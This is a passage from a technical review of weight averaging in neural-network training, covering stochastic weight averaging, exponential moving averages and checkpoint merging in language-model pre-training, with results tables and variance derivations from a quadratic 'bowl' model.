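Whether skipping iterates is useful depends on the noise model. With independent noise, skipping can only increase the variance of a long average, as the fall from 53 to 48 to 20 illustrates. With distance-dependent noise, skipping also moves the averaged iterates further apart, which may compensate for having fewer of them. Granziol and colleagues tested different averaging frequencies on a small language model and an image classifier. Averaging less often gave very slightly better results on both. Averaging once per epoch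 also took about half as long as averaging at every step, 10 seconds per epoch instead of 20. These results are a good reason to average sparsely, but such small differences are weak evidence for either noise model.

Their distance measurements do not clearly support the theorem. The benefit of averaging grew when they used more *weight decay*, a setting that pulls all weights toward zero during training. But raising weight decay from 0 to 0.0005 reduced the mean distance between the averaged checkpoints from 17.7 to 13.9, whereas under the theorem it should have increased. The distance relative to the size of the weights did increase, from 0.11 to 0.22. Granziol and colleagues then proved a version of the theorem that uses relative distance. Because they adopted this measure after seeing the data, the agreement is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

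They have more direct evidence that similarity between checkpoints limits the gain from averaging. Averaging helped less with Adam than with SGD, and the outputs of Adam's checkpoints were more alike. When they switched to AdamW, a variant that applies weight decay separately from Adam's step-size adjustment, the outputs became more varied than SGD's and averaging reduced the error by more. In another experiment, they either cut the learning rate tenfold at epoch 60 or kept it high and began averaging. Averaging gave the lower test error at every level of weight decay they tried.

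### Checkpoints hundreds of steps apart

Training runs for language models usually save checkpoints hundreds or thousands of steps apart, so their correlations should be much lower than those of successive iterates. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *MaP*, rely on this. Their aim is to measure progress during pre-training more reliably, since benchmark scores can jump up and down from one checkpoint to the next. At each evaluation they average the last few checkpoints and test the merged model, while training continues from the unmerged weights. (MaP combines this merging with Pass@k, a way of scoring several attempts at each problem.)

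In their main analysis, Wang and colleagues assume that noise is independent across checkpoints, so merging N checkpoints divides the noise variance by N. In an appendix, they allow for correlation and derive the usual formula for correlated errors, but argue that the mean correlation is close to zero in practice. They cite Mandt and colleagues for the claim that correlations decay exponentially with time, and note that their own checkpoints are billions of tokens apart. They therefore call independence "a highly accurate approximation", though they do not measure the correlation in the appendix.

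In their main experiment on the number of merged checkpoints, they saved one every 12.5 billion tokens. Each batch held about 16 million tokens, so neighbouring checkpoints were roughly 750 steps apart. Along a direction with ηλ = 0.01, the correlation over 750 steps is about 0.0005, and four checkpoints are equivalent to four independent ones. With ηλ = 0.001, the correlation is 0.47 and four checkpoints are equivalent to about two independent ones. With ηλ = 0.0001, it is 0.93 and they are equivalent to 1.1. The correlation is below 0.01 only if ηλ is above about 0.006.

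Exponential decay is therefore not enough to establish independence, because the rate of decay depends on curvature. The defence holds only in steep directions, since correlation decays too slowly in flat ones. These models were trained with AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight, so the relevant curvature is that of the rescaled problem. Rescaling changes which directions are flat, but some remain flat. Spacing checkpoints further apart also cannot remove run-level error, because every later checkpoint of the run contains it by definition.

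The measured gains are still substantial. Wang and colleagues measure how consistently scores rise during training with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if every later checkpoint scores higher than every earlier one and near 0 if the scores fluctuate at random. Merging four checkpoints raised τ on 13 of 14 benchmarks, including from 0.24 to 0.75 on the reading test RACE. The exception was the knowledge test MMLU, where τ fell from 0.25 to 0.20. The mean over the 14 benchmarks was 0.32 without merging, 0.49 with four checkpoints, 0.58 with eight and 0.51 with twelve. The decline at twelve may reflect lag, since a wider window includes older weights, but τ is also noisy.

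In a separate comparison of three models on four mathematics and coding benchmarks, merging five checkpoints raised the mean τ in all three:

| Model | Single checkpoints | Five merged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| 4 billion parameters | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 8 billion parameters | 0.65 | 0.73 |

Almost all of the smallest model's improvement came from one coding benchmark, HumanEval, where τ rose from 0.13 to 0.71. It fell slightly on the model's two mathematics benchmarks.

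A moving average of the scores would also produce a smoother curve, so a smoother curve does not by itself show that merging removed noise from the weights. Wang and colleagues compared the two methods and found that the merged model scored higher than both the average of its members' scores and the best single checkpoint in the window. The bowl model predicts this if the members' errors partly cancel, so at least some of the noise in these checkpoints must have been uncorrelated, but the result does not show that the variance fell by the full factor of N.

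Kendall's τ cannot detect run-level error. A chance offset that lowers all of a run's scores equally leaves their order unchanged, so a run with a large offset can still have a τ of 1. The paper also reports that merging reduces variance between runs, but it bases this on three runs trained on different corpora, one each for mathematics, code and general knowledge. Merging smoothed their curves and made it clearer which corpus was best for which benchmark. This helps a team choose between corpora, but separating run-level error from the effect of the corpus would take repeated runs on the same data.

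### How long a run keeps its noise

Backour, Lukoianov and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance as Variance Matching*, offer an indirect measurement of how much error the checkpoints of one run share. They study diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. A common way to improve the images, called *guidance*, uses a strong model and a weak one:

guided prediction = weak + s × (strong − weak)

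With a scale s above 1, the result moves past the strong model's prediction, away from the weak model's. The weak model can be an earlier checkpoint from the strong model's run or a model from a separate run. Errors the two models share cancel in their difference. A checkpoint that shares much of the strong model's error therefore gives a smaller difference and needs a larger scale to have the same effect. Comparing the best scales for a checkpoint and for a model from a separate run gives an estimate of how much error the checkpoint shares with the strong model.

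In the simplest version of the theory, a network's prediction is the average of all the relevant examples it was trained on. The final model's average therefore includes every example used by an earlier checkpoint, plus the later ones. If the checkpoint comes a fraction r of the way through training, its error has a correlation of √r with the final model's error. Its best scale should then be √[(1 + r)/(1 − r)] times that of a separate run. This ratio is 1.29 a quarter of the way through training and 2.65 three quarters of the way through.

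Backour and colleagues trained two small image models that differed only in their random seed and took weak models from both runs at the same stages. For checkpoints from the first quarter of training, the measured ratio was 1.0, so they behaved like independent models. The ratio was higher for checkpoints from the halfway point onward. At three quarters it reached 1.6 or 2.2, depending on the measure of image quality, which is below the predicted 2.65.

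Their explanation is that training gradually forgets. Each SGD step moves the weights toward the current batch, so old batches count for less and less. This matches the derivation for a single direction, where a kick from k steps ago survives with a factor of (1 − ηλ)^k. They fitted an exponential memory to the measured ratios and obtained a memory length of 0.69 of the whole training run. Their formulas then imply the following correlations with the final model:

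| Point in training | If nothing is forgotten | With the fitted memory |
|---|---|---|
| One eighth | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| One quarter | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| One half | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| Three quarters | 0.87 | 0.67 |

These values are rough. Backour and colleagues caution that more direct estimates give a shorter memory, and that the fitted length is a summary of the scale ratios, not a literal measurement of SGD's memory. For some early checkpoints, guidance did not improve one of the two quality measures, so the best scale was 1 for both kinds of weak model and the ratio was therefore 1. All the models compared were EMAs of their runs' weights, not raw checkpoints.

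Even so, the results qualify the argument by Ramé and colleagues that checkpoints of one run are highly correlated because they share so much of their history. A run can lose most of the noise it picked up early. But the checkpoints that behave most independently come from early in training, when the model is much worse. Averaging them in would reduce variance but increase bias. The later checkpoints are good enough to average but share more of their errors.

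If the seed caused a large error early in training that lasted to the end, even early checkpoints would share it with the final model, and they would need larger scales than a separate run. The ratios near 1 suggest that these image models had little such error. Another experiment, with two seeds of the same small model, also suggests this. Guiding one seed with the other improved image quality when the models were EMAs over a short stretch of training. The improvement halved with a somewhat longer EMA and vanished with one about three times as long as the first. Backour and colleagues infer that guidance between seeds amplifies the variation left by stochastic training, and that a longer EMA averages this variation away. If so, much of the difference between the two seeds was within-run noise, which averaging checkpoints of a single run can remove.

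## Stochastic weight averaging

Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) keeps a training run moving around a low-loss region and averages the checkpoints collected there. It applies the theory of long averages to deep networks, though their loss surfaces do not meet the theory's assumptions.

### The algorithm

The method of Izmailov and colleagues begins with ordinary training, which brings the network to a good region. This phase can last for the full training budget or stop early, for example at 75% of it. The remaining steps are:

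1. Copy the current weights into a second set, which will hold the average.
2. Continue training at a constant learning rate, or at a cyclical one that falls during each cycle and then jumps back up.
3. Take a checkpoint at the end of every epoch if the rate is constant, or at the lowest rate in each cycle if it is cyclical.
4. Update the average: new average = (n × old average + checkpoint) / (n + 1), where n counts the sets of weights already in it, including the starting weights.
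5. After training, recompute the network's batch-normalisation statistics.

The update in step 4 counts every checkpoint equally without storing them all. It needs memory for one extra copy of the weights. Izmailov and colleagues estimate that this increases training memory by roughly 10% even for a large network, because the intermediate values computed during training take up much more memory than the weights.

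Step 5 applies to networks with *batch-normalisation* layers, which are common in image classifiers. These layers rescale intermediate values using means and standard deviations that the program collects during training. The network was never run with the averaged weights during training, so the program must make one more pass over the data to collect these statistics.

### Why the learning rate stays high

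Ordinary training lowers the learning rate near the end to reduce within-run noise. SWA keeps the rate high and relies on averaging checkpoints to remove the noise. The high rate makes the checkpoints less correlated. At a very low rate, they are nearly identical and averaging them changes little.

Izmailov and colleagues also give a geometric argument, based on a model from Mandt and colleagues in which checkpoints scatter around the minimum like draws from a Gaussian distribution. In a space with many dimensions, almost all draws lie at about the same distance from the minimum. With 25 million weights, each with a standard deviation of 1, that distance is about 5,000 and varies by only about 1 from draw to draw. A run could continue indefinitely without coming near the minimum, but the average of 25 uncorrelated checkpoints would be only about 1,000 away.

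Averaging can remove much of the noise in weights trained without learning-rate decay. Izmailov and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, for 300 epochs at a constant learning rate of 0.05. They averaged the weights from the end of each epoch, starting at epoch 140. The individual checkpoints classified about 65% of the test images correctly, and their average classified 81.7%. Conventional training with a falling learning rate reached 80.8% in 200 epochs.

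They still recommend starting from a conventionally trained network, which makes SWA faster and more stable. When they compared schedules on another network, higher constant learning rates generally made the average improve faster, but the best results usually came from a rate between the highest and lowest values of the ordinary schedule.

### Results in image classification

The main experiments of 2018 used CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten classes. For each network, Izmailov and colleagues defined one budget as the number of epochs after which conventional training stopped improving. For the three networks below, they trained conventionally for about 75% of a budget and then ran SWA at a constant rate. Except for one budget's worth of conventional training, which serves as the baseline, all the accuracies are for SWA:

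| Dataset and network | Conventional | SWA, 1 budget | SWA, 1.5 budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 72.55% | 73.91% | 74.27% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-164 | 78.49% | 79.77% | 80.35% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 80.82% | 81.46% | 82.15% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 93.25% | 93.59% | 93.64% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-164 | 95.28% | 95.56% | 95.83% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 96.18% | 96.45% | 96.79% |

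With equal training, SWA gained between 0.6 and 1.4 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and about 0.3 on CIFAR-10. Each figure is a mean over three runs.

On the larger ImageNet dataset, adding ten epochs of SWA to fully trained networks raised accuracy from 76.15% to 76.97% for ResNet-50, from 78.31% to 78.94% for ResNet-152 and from 77.65% to 78.44% for DenseNet-161. This comparison is less controlled than the one on CIFAR because the baselines had no extra training.

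Izmailov and colleagues designed SWA as a substitute for *fast geometric ensembling* that needs less computation. Fast geometric ensembling combines the predictions of networks taken from a single run with a cyclical learning rate. With the same amount of training computation, ensembles of 6 to 12 networks were slightly more accurate than SWA on CIFAR-100 and slightly less accurate on CIFAR-10. In a test with ResNet-164, consecutive members of the ensemble gave the same label to at most 87% of the test images, while the ensemble and a network with the average of its members' weights gave the same label to 95%. The checkpoints were therefore close enough together, as the lemma of Ramé and colleagues requires, for weight averaging to approximate prediction averaging.

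### Flat minima or lower variance?

Izmailov and colleagues attribute much of SWA's success to *flat minima*, wide regions in which the loss changes little when the weights change. They observed that the surfaces of training loss and test error have similar shapes but are slightly offset. Weights in the middle of a wide flat region of the training loss therefore still have low test error, while weights near its edge may fall where test error rises steeply.

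In their CIFAR-100 measurements, the final SGD weights lay near the edge of a flat region and the SWA weights lay closer to its centre. Along ten random directions, loss and error rose more slowly around the SWA weights than around the SGD weights. The SWA weights had a slightly higher training loss than the SGD weights, but their test error was about 1.5 percentage points lower.

If the loss were exactly quadratic, its curvature would be the same everywhere, so averaging would bring the weights nearer the minimum but not into a flatter region. The flatness explanation therefore requires a region of the loss surface with a flat bottom and sides that grow steeper.

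Ramé and colleagues dispute this explanation in cases of *distribution shift*, where the test data differ from the training data, as when a classifier trained on photographs, product images and clip art is tested on paintings. Cha and colleagues had earlier argued that weight averaging works in such cases because it finds flatter minima. They had developed SWAD, a form of SWA that chooses which part of the run to average so as to avoid overfitting. Their theory bounds the test error by the sum of the difference between the training and test data, the worst training loss within a small distance of the weights, and a term for the network's complexity. A flatter minimum lowers the second term by the same amount whether the shift is large or small, so, as Ramé and colleagues point out, flatness gives no special protection against distribution shift.

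Their strongest evidence comes from *sharpness-aware minimisation* (SAM), a training method that seeks flatness directly by minimising the highest loss in a small neighbourhood of the current weights. Ramé and colleagues reproduce the results of Cha and colleagues on DomainBed, a set of image benchmarks for distribution shift. The figures are mean accuracies over five datasets:

| Training method | Without averaging | With SWAD |
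|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.3% | 66.9% |
| SAM | 64.5% | 65.5% |

SAM improved on ordinary training by 1.2 points, while averaging improved on it by 3.6. Using both was worse than averaging alone.

Ramé and colleagues measured the total curvature over all directions on one dataset, OfficeHome, to check whether SAM had failed to find flat minima. SAM's solutions were about as flat as those from averaging. Combining the two methods gave flatter solutions than either alone, but averaging without SAM produced the most accurate network.

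Under the variance explanation, this result comes from the similarity of the checkpoints. Ramé and colleagues found that two checkpoints of a SAM run made more similar predictions than two from an ordinary run, so averaging had less error to cancel. Averages of separate runs showed the same pattern. Single networks scored 62.9% with ordinary training and 63.5% with SAM, a difference well within the noise, but averages of twenty networks scored 67.3% with ordinary training and 66.7% with SAM.

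The DomainBed results and the failure of averaging on the misleading colours of ColoredMNIST both suggest that averaging helps by lowering variance, rather than through flatness alone. If lower variance explains the benefit, averaging should help more on unfamiliar inputs, less when the averaged models are more alike, and not at all with mistakes that every model makes. If flatness alone explained it, any method that found equally flat minima should do equally well, and making an average flatter should improve it.

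This evidence does not rule out a role for flatness. The curvature measurements cover one dataset and one definition of flatness, and Ramé and colleagues accept that SAM and weight averaging work well together when the test data resemble the training data. In the bowl model, expected excess loss is half the curvature times the variance, so lowering either should help. But a method that lowers the curvature while making checkpoints more alike can make their average worse.

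### Averages of recent checkpoints

Original SWA produces one network at the end of training. Language-model teams also use a moving average that is available throughout the run. In *Stop Wasting My Time!*, Kaddour (2022) proposed *latest weight averaging* (LAWA), an equal average of the k most recent checkpoints. The weights are still changing substantially in the middle of training, so an average over the whole run would include many outdated checkpoints.

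LAWA, averaging six checkpoints that were each taken at the end of an epoch, reached about 66% accuracy on ImageNet roughly 40 epochs before the unaveraged run did. Kaddour equates this lead to 68 GPU hours. The lead shrank towards the end of training, and LAWA reached the highest accuracy, about 76%, barely earlier than the unaveraged run. On a small language model, RoBERTa-Base, LAWA reached the unaveraged run's best validation loss about 45 epochs sooner and finished with a noticeably lower loss.

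Averaging saves training time only if a team stops the run once the averaged network is good enough, because averaging does not make the run itself faster. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) estimates that stopping at a known target would save about 15% of the GPU hours on AlgoPerf, a suite of training benchmarks.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models*, tested equal averages on a much larger scale and called the method *pre-trained model averaging* (PMA). Many of their models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters to process each token. At a constant learning rate, PMA raised the HumanEval coding score from 31.1 to 36.6 for a model with 13 billion parameters and from 54.3 to 61.6 for one with 100 billion. The gains were smaller on some other benchmarks, where the larger models already scored close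 to the maximum.

Li and colleagues explain the gains with the bowl model. If two checkpoints have errors a and b in one direction, the merged model has a lower loss than the average of their two losses when 2ab < a² + b². This is equivalent to (a − b)² > 0, so it holds for any two checkpoints whose errors differ, however strongly those errors are correlated. Li and colleagues argue that the condition is easier to satisfy when the errors have opposite signs, and that merging therefore works because checkpoints complement one another, but the condition doesn't require opposite signs. It is harder for a merged model to beat the latest checkpoint, because the older ones may be worse.

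The benefit may also disappear if training continues. When Li and colleagues started a further stage of pre-training from merged weights, the loss was slightly lower at first than with unmerged weights, but ended at about the same level. This is expected if merging mainly removes within-run noise, since more training puts the noise back.

Some developers release the merged weights as their base model, as SK Telecom did in August 2026 with the 688-billion-parameter A.X K2. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* states that the six averaged checkpoints are only 25 training steps apart, in a window covering about 8 billion tokens, a thousandth of the pre-training data. According to the report, averaging both lowered variance and produced a flatter solution, and the merged model was consistently stronger than any single checkpoint in the window.

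Such close spacing limits how much variance the average can remove. For six equally weighted checkpoints 25 steps apart, the bowl model gives an effective number of independent checkpoints of 5.3 in directions where ηλ is 0.1, but only 1.5 where it is 0.01 and 1.05 where it is 0.001. The advantage of a short window is that it includes no outdated checkpoints.

Other teams use much longer windows. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), which describes a language model from NVIDIA, tested moving windows of 125, 250 and 500 billion tokens during pre-training. The base model that NVIDIA chose for further training was a merge over 500 billion tokens, about 60 times the window used for A.X K2.

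### When more checkpoints hurt

Averaging over a longer window cancels more independent noise but includes older weights. In Kaddour's experiments, averaging more than 16 checkpoints gave worse results than averaging fewer. Li and colleagues found that the best window depends on the stage of training. After 204 billion tokens, averages of checkpoints 16 or 32 billion tokens apart were worse than the unaveraged model, because they included weights from the unstable early phase. By the end of training, the spacing mattered much less, and averaging 15 checkpoints scored nearly a point higher than averaging three.

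Ousherovitch and Wang (2026), in *Terminal Shrinkage Averaging Reveals a Schedule-Estimator Interaction in LLM Pretraining*, measured more precisely how much old checkpoints worsen an average. They trained a 12-layer language model with 286 million parameters for 3,000 steps of 32,768 tokens each. The learning rate fell to 10% of its peak and then stayed there. They repeated the run five times from the same starting weights with different data orders, and compared several averages with each run's final weights.

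The table gives the change in validation loss, in bits per byte of text, with 95% confidence intervals across the five runs. Negative values are improvements. The mean age is the average number of steps between the checkpoints and the end of training, weighted by each checkpoint's share of the weight average.

| Average | Window | Mean age | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal shrinkage: 8 checkpoints, 32 steps apart, with extra weight on the last | 224 steps | 62 steps | −0.002070 ± 0.000205 |
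| Checkpoint EMA: 16 checkpoints, 16 steps apart | 240 steps | 103 steps | −0.001113 ± 0.000250 |
| Equal: 8 checkpoints, 32 steps apart | 224 steps | 112 steps | −0.000684 ± 0.000261 |
| Equal, SWA-style: 32 checkpoints, 16 steps apart | 496 steps | 248 steps | +0.000775 ± 0.000375 |
| Equal: 16 checkpoints, 64 steps apart | 960 steps | 480 steps | +0.005222 ± 0.000626 |

The long SWA-style average was worse than the final weights, while the EMA was better. The length of the window made more difference than the shape of the weighting. An equal average over a window about as short as the EMA's also improved on the final weights, and the oldest checkpoint in this EMA still counts nearly half as much as the newest, so these results do not show that equal weighting is a mistake.

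*Terminal shrinkage averaging*, the method that Ousherovitch and Wang propose, is a compromise between the final weights and an equal average:

returned weights = (1 − α) × final weights + α × average of recent checkpoints

In the table, α is 0.55. The expected excess loss is a quadratic function of α. Averaging removes noise but adds *lag*, the increase in loss from moving back towards older weights.

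A partial average can reduce the loss even when an equal average of the checkpoints increases it. Suppose that, in one direction with curvature 1, the final weights are on average 0.1 from the minimum, with a noise variance of 0.04. Suppose also that an equal average of eight checkpoints, with uncorrelated noise of the same size, is on average 0.25 from the minimum because it includes older weights. The expected excess loss is then 0.025 for the final weights, 0.034 for the equal average, and 0.022 for a partial average with α = 0.5.

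The balance also depends on the final learning rate. The equal average of eight checkpoints was better than the final weights when the rate fell to 10% of its peak, but worse by 0.000734 in a separate set of five runs where it fell to 5%. The best α rose from 0.40 to 0.55 to 0.70 as Ousherovitch and Wang raised the final rate from 5% to 10% to 15%. Raising the rate from 5% to 15% made the final weights worse by 0.003757 but improved the partial average by 0.000844. A team that plans to average its checkpoints may therefore want a higher final learning rate than one that does not.

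All these effects are small. On a 22-layer model, the higher final rate and partial averaging together lowered the loss by about 0.1%, from 0.7202 to 0.7196, over three seeds.

A low final learning rate may also explain the weak results in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026). The developers tried 22 merges, and the best was an equal average of all 13 checkpoints from the final stage, when the learning rate was falling. It brought small gains in German and small losses in English, and did not clearly beat the single checkpoint they had already selected. Since they picked the best of 22 merges on the same benchmarks, the gains may be partly luck.

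Including old checkpoints does not always harm an average. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) studies models that continue pre-training on long texts at a constant learning rate. An equal average of four checkpoints worked about as well when they were spread over three quarters of this training as when they were close together. The wider spacings gave slightly lower prediction error on long texts, by about 0.01. These models had already completed their main pre-training, so their weights may have been moving slowly enough for lag to do little harm.

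### Slow drift

The average lags when a run is still moving steadily in one direction while bouncing around in others. *Extra-Merge* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this with a *river-valley* model of the loss surface. The river is a nearly flat direction along which the loss falls slowly, and the valley walls are the steep directions on either side. Gradient noise makes the weights bounce between the walls as they drift along the river.

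In this model, the average of N well-spaced checkpoints has about 1/N of a single checkpoint's squared distance from the river. The drift along the river does not cancel, because all the checkpoints are moving the same way, so the average is further upstream than the latest checkpoint.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on language models with 124 million to 2 billion parameters. They first measured the loss along the straight line between neighbouring checkpoints of a small model. The loss dipped in the middle between raw checkpoints 500 steps apart, as it would if they were on opposite walls of a valley. It fell steadily from the older to the newer when the endpoints were neighbouring averages of eight checkpoints.

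They then used *principal component analysis*, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. For five successive merged checkpoints, one direction accounted for more than 94% of the variation. Raw checkpoints varied along several directions and moved back and forth along the main one.

The 94% figure is weaker evidence of drift than it appears. Successive averages of eight checkpoints share seven of them, so each average tends to move in nearly the same direction as the one before. A random walk with no drift, in a space with very many dimensions, would put about 96% of the variation of five such averages in one direction. Smoothing a random walk can therefore concentrate its variation in this way when the sequence of overlapping averages is short, contrary to what Zhou and colleagues argue.

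Moving further along the same direction gives better evidence. Extra-Merge takes the main direction of the last four merged checkpoints, moves the newest one forward along it in small steps for as long as its validation loss stays below the starting value, and keeps the best point. This lowered the loss below that of the plain average for every model tested, without any further training. The plain average was therefore not far enough along this direction.

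On Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters, the mean score on four benchmarks was 56.88% for the raw checkpoint, 57.07% for an equal average of recent checkpoints and 57.47% for Extra-Merge. The search set how far to move based on the mean benchmark score, so part of Extra-Merge's gain over the equal average may come from fitting those benchmarks.

In the smaller models, plain averaging lost its advantage over the raw weights as the learning rate decayed, while Extra-Merge kept a lower loss than both. At a low learning rate, the weights oscillate little, so averaging has little effect, but the loss can still fall as the weights move further along the valley floor of the loss landscape.

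## Exponential moving averages and their link to learning-rate decay

An equal average needs a window, so someone has to decide when averaging should begin. An EMA avoids that decision. After each training step, the program updates the average, a, with the current weights, w:

a ← βa + (1 − β)w

The *decay factor* β is usually between 0.9 and 0.9999. After repeated updates, weights from k steps ago make up a share (1 − β)β^k of the average. With β = 0.999, weights from 1,000 steps ago count for 37% as much as the newest, and the latest 1,000 steps make up 63% of the average. An EMA therefore mostly reflects about the last 1/(1 − β) steps.

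After n steps, the starting weights make up a share β^n of the EMA. With β = 0.999, that is 37% after 1,000 steps and less than 0.005% after 10,000. Li and Gu (2025), in *Understanding SGD with Exponential Moving Average*, prove that in linear regression the error left over from the starting weights shrinks exponentially with an EMA, but not with an equal average of every step. They also prove that the EMA always has less variance than the unaveraged weights. An equal average over the last part of the run can do about as well, but only if the team knows in advance when training will end.

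### How much noise remains

Along one direction of the bowl model, the weights have a steady variance v and a step-to-step correlation φ = 1 − ηλ. Let A be the variance of the EMA and C its covariance with the current weights.

Only a fraction φ of the old error survives a step, so the old EMA has a covariance of φC with the new weights. The update then gives

C = βφC + (1 − β)v, so C = (1 − β)v / (1 − βφ)

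Squaring the update gives the variance:

A = β²A + 2β(1 − β)φC + (1 − β)²v

Substituting C and solving for A gives the share of the variance that remains, a formula that Hu and colleagues also prove:

A/v = (1 − β)(1 + βφ) / [(1 + β)(1 − βφ)]

| Correlation φ | β = 0.99 | β = 0.999 | β = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.7% | 0.94% | 0.09% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 9.1% | 0.99% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 50% | 9.1% |
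| 0.9999 | 99% | 91% | 50% |

With β = 0.999, the EMA removes nearly all the noise variance in a steep direction where φ is 0.9, but only 9% of it in a flat direction where φ is 0.9999. When β and φ are both close to 1, the share of variance left is approximately the run's memory, 1/(1 − φ) steps, divided by the sum of that memory and the EMA's memory, 1/(1 − β) steps. In the flat direction, the run's memory is 10,000 steps and the EMA's is 1,000, so about 10/11, or 91%, of the variance remains.

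### Lag

A longer memory removes more noise but leaves the average further behind. Suppose the weights move by the same amount at every step, so that their position at step t is t. The EMA moves at the same speed, L steps behind. Its position is t − L now and was t − 1 − L one step ago, so the update requires

t − L = β(t − 1 − L) + (1 − β)t

and therefore L = β/(1 − β). With β = 0.999, the EMA is 999 steps behind. An equal average of the last 1,999 steps has exactly the same lag and, if the steps are uncorrelated, the same variance. An EMA with a memory of 1,000 steps is thus comparable to an equal window of about 2,000.

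The trade-off can be seen in a hypothetical run that bounces between the walls of a valley while drifting along its floor. The bouncing adds 0.05 to the loss and has a step-to-step correlation of 0.99, and the drift lowers the loss by 0.00001 per step. The table shows how much the loss exceeds that of noise-free weights at the run's current point along the valley.

| β | From noise | From lag | Total |
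|---|---|---|---|
| No averaging | 0.0500 | 0 | 0.0500 |
| 0.99 | 0.0250 | 0.0010 | 0.0260 |
| 0.999 | 0.0045 | 0.0100 | 0.0145 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0005 | 0.1000 | 0.1005 |

The longest memory is worse than no averaging. If the drift were ten times faster, as it might be early in training, β = 0.99 would be the best of these choices.

Block and Zhang (2025) try to remove the lag in *EMA Without the Lag*. In the bowl model, the average of n steps differs from pure averaged noise by the distance between the first and last weights, divided by ηλn. Adding that amount back gives an unbiased estimate of the minimum, and they prove that no other unbiased estimate from the same run has a lower expected error. The correction requires the curvature, which takes a lot of computation to measure in a large network. Their practical method instead starts with an ordinary EMA and adds a gradually shrinking multiple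 of the distance the weights have travelled. When they fine-tuned language models, this method improved faster than the plain EMA and reached better final scores.

Removing all the bias makes the estimate noisy in flat directions. With ηλ = 0.0001 and 1,000 steps, the exactly corrected estimate has about 20 times the steady-state variance of a single set of weights, so accepting some lag can be better.

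### EMA in image classification

By 2024, many training methods combined an EMA with other techniques, which made its effect hard to isolate. Morales-Brotons and colleagues studied it alone on three datasets of small photographs. They trained each network by SGD with momentum, lowered the learning rate to zero along a cosine curve, and kept five EMAs with different decay factors during training. The longest averaged over about 8,000 steps. They used validation data to choose the epoch at which to stop the EMA, then compared the EMA weights with the run's final weights and with SWA. The table shows mean test accuracy over three runs.

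| Dataset and network | Final weights | EMA | SWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 77.63% | 78.55% | 78.69% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 72.82% | 73.64% | 73.28% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 81.07% | 82.72% | 82.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95.25% | 95.62% | 95.75% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 66.03% | 67.97% | 68.11% |

The EMA gained between 0.4 and 1.9 percentage points, about as much as SWA. It always peaked in the first three quarters of training, while the learning rate was still fairly high. As the rate approached zero, the EMA lost accuracy and ended up matching the run's own weights. The table therefore compares averaging at a high learning rate with lowering the rate until the noise disappears, as two ways to finish training.

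These two finishes gave noticeably different networks. When Morales-Brotons and colleagues froze a network trained on Tiny-ImageNet and trained only a new final layer for CIFAR-100, accuracy was 57.8% with EMA weights and 52.8% with the run's final weights. The EMA network's confidence scores were also usually closer to its actual accuracy. They conjecture that gradient noise at a high learning rate leads the network to learn more general features, and that averaging lets training stop while the rate is still high and still produce an accurate network.

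The difference was largest when the training labels were unreliable. On CIFAR-100N, where people had mislabelled about 40% of the training images, the EMA's accuracy peaked at 65.2% at epoch 100 and fell to 55.5% by the end of training. The best unaveraged network was 9.65 points below the EMA's peak. DivideMix, a specialised method that trains two networks and corrects the labels during training, reached 71.1%.

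The network memorised the wrong labels only once the learning rate was low, which suggests why the EMA helped. At the earlier, higher rate, its weights were too noisy to be accurate, and the EMA removed that noise.

Morales-Brotons and colleagues also measured *churn*, the share of test images that two reruns with different seeds classify differently. For ResNet-18, the EMA with the lowest validation loss reduced churn from 18.8% to 11.7% on CIFAR-100 and from 29.4% to 15.3% on Tiny-ImageNet. Averaging out noise within each run probably does not explain the whole reduction, because the learning rate had fallen to zero by the end of training, leaving little of that noise in the final weights. Some of the disagreement probably arose in the last, low-rate phase of training, which the EMA did not include. The experiments do not separate the effect of averaging from that of stopping early, and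 they cover only image classification.

### Why averaging resembles a lower learning rate

In the bowl model, the steady variance of the weights is nearly proportional to the learning rate, so halving the rate halves the variance. Averaging two uncorrelated checkpoints also halves it. Sandler, Zhmoginov and colleagues (2023), in *Training trajectories, mini-batch losses and the curious role of the learning rate*, extend this to correlated checkpoints. In a direction with curvature λ, the midpoint of two checkpoints k steps apart has about the same variance as a run with the learning rate

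effective rate = η × [1 + (1 − ηλ)^k] / 2

For checkpoints 100 steps apart, this rate is half the actual rate in a steep direction where ηλ is 0.1, but 99.5% of it in a flat direction where ηλ is 0.0001. The average therefore behaves like a low-rate run in steep directions and a full-rate run in flat ones. Halving the actual rate would also slow the descent along the flat directions, where a run has furthest to go.

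Sandler and colleagues simulated this with a fast direction of curvature 1 and a slow direction of curvature 0.015. They compared an EMA of a run at a learning rate of 0.05 with an unaveraged run at 0.02. The EMA reached a much lower final loss than its own run, without converging as slowly as the run at 0.02. If the stated decay of 450 steps is the EMA's memory, then by the variance formula it leaves about 4% of the noise in the fast direction and 75% in the slow one.

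Their second argument covers stretches of training that are too short for the noise to settle. Each set of weights is an earlier set plus all the updates made since, so the latest updates are present in only some of the sets being averaged. If the gradient on any given batch would hardly change over the stretch, scaling down an update has the same effect as having made it with a lower learning rate. Each kind of average then corresponds to a schedule:

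| Average | Equivalent learning rate |
|---|---|
| Midpoint of two checkpoints | Half the actual rate between them |
| Equal average of the last k steps | Falls in a straight line from the actual rate to nearly zero |
| EMA | 1 − β^m times the actual rate, for the update m steps from the end |

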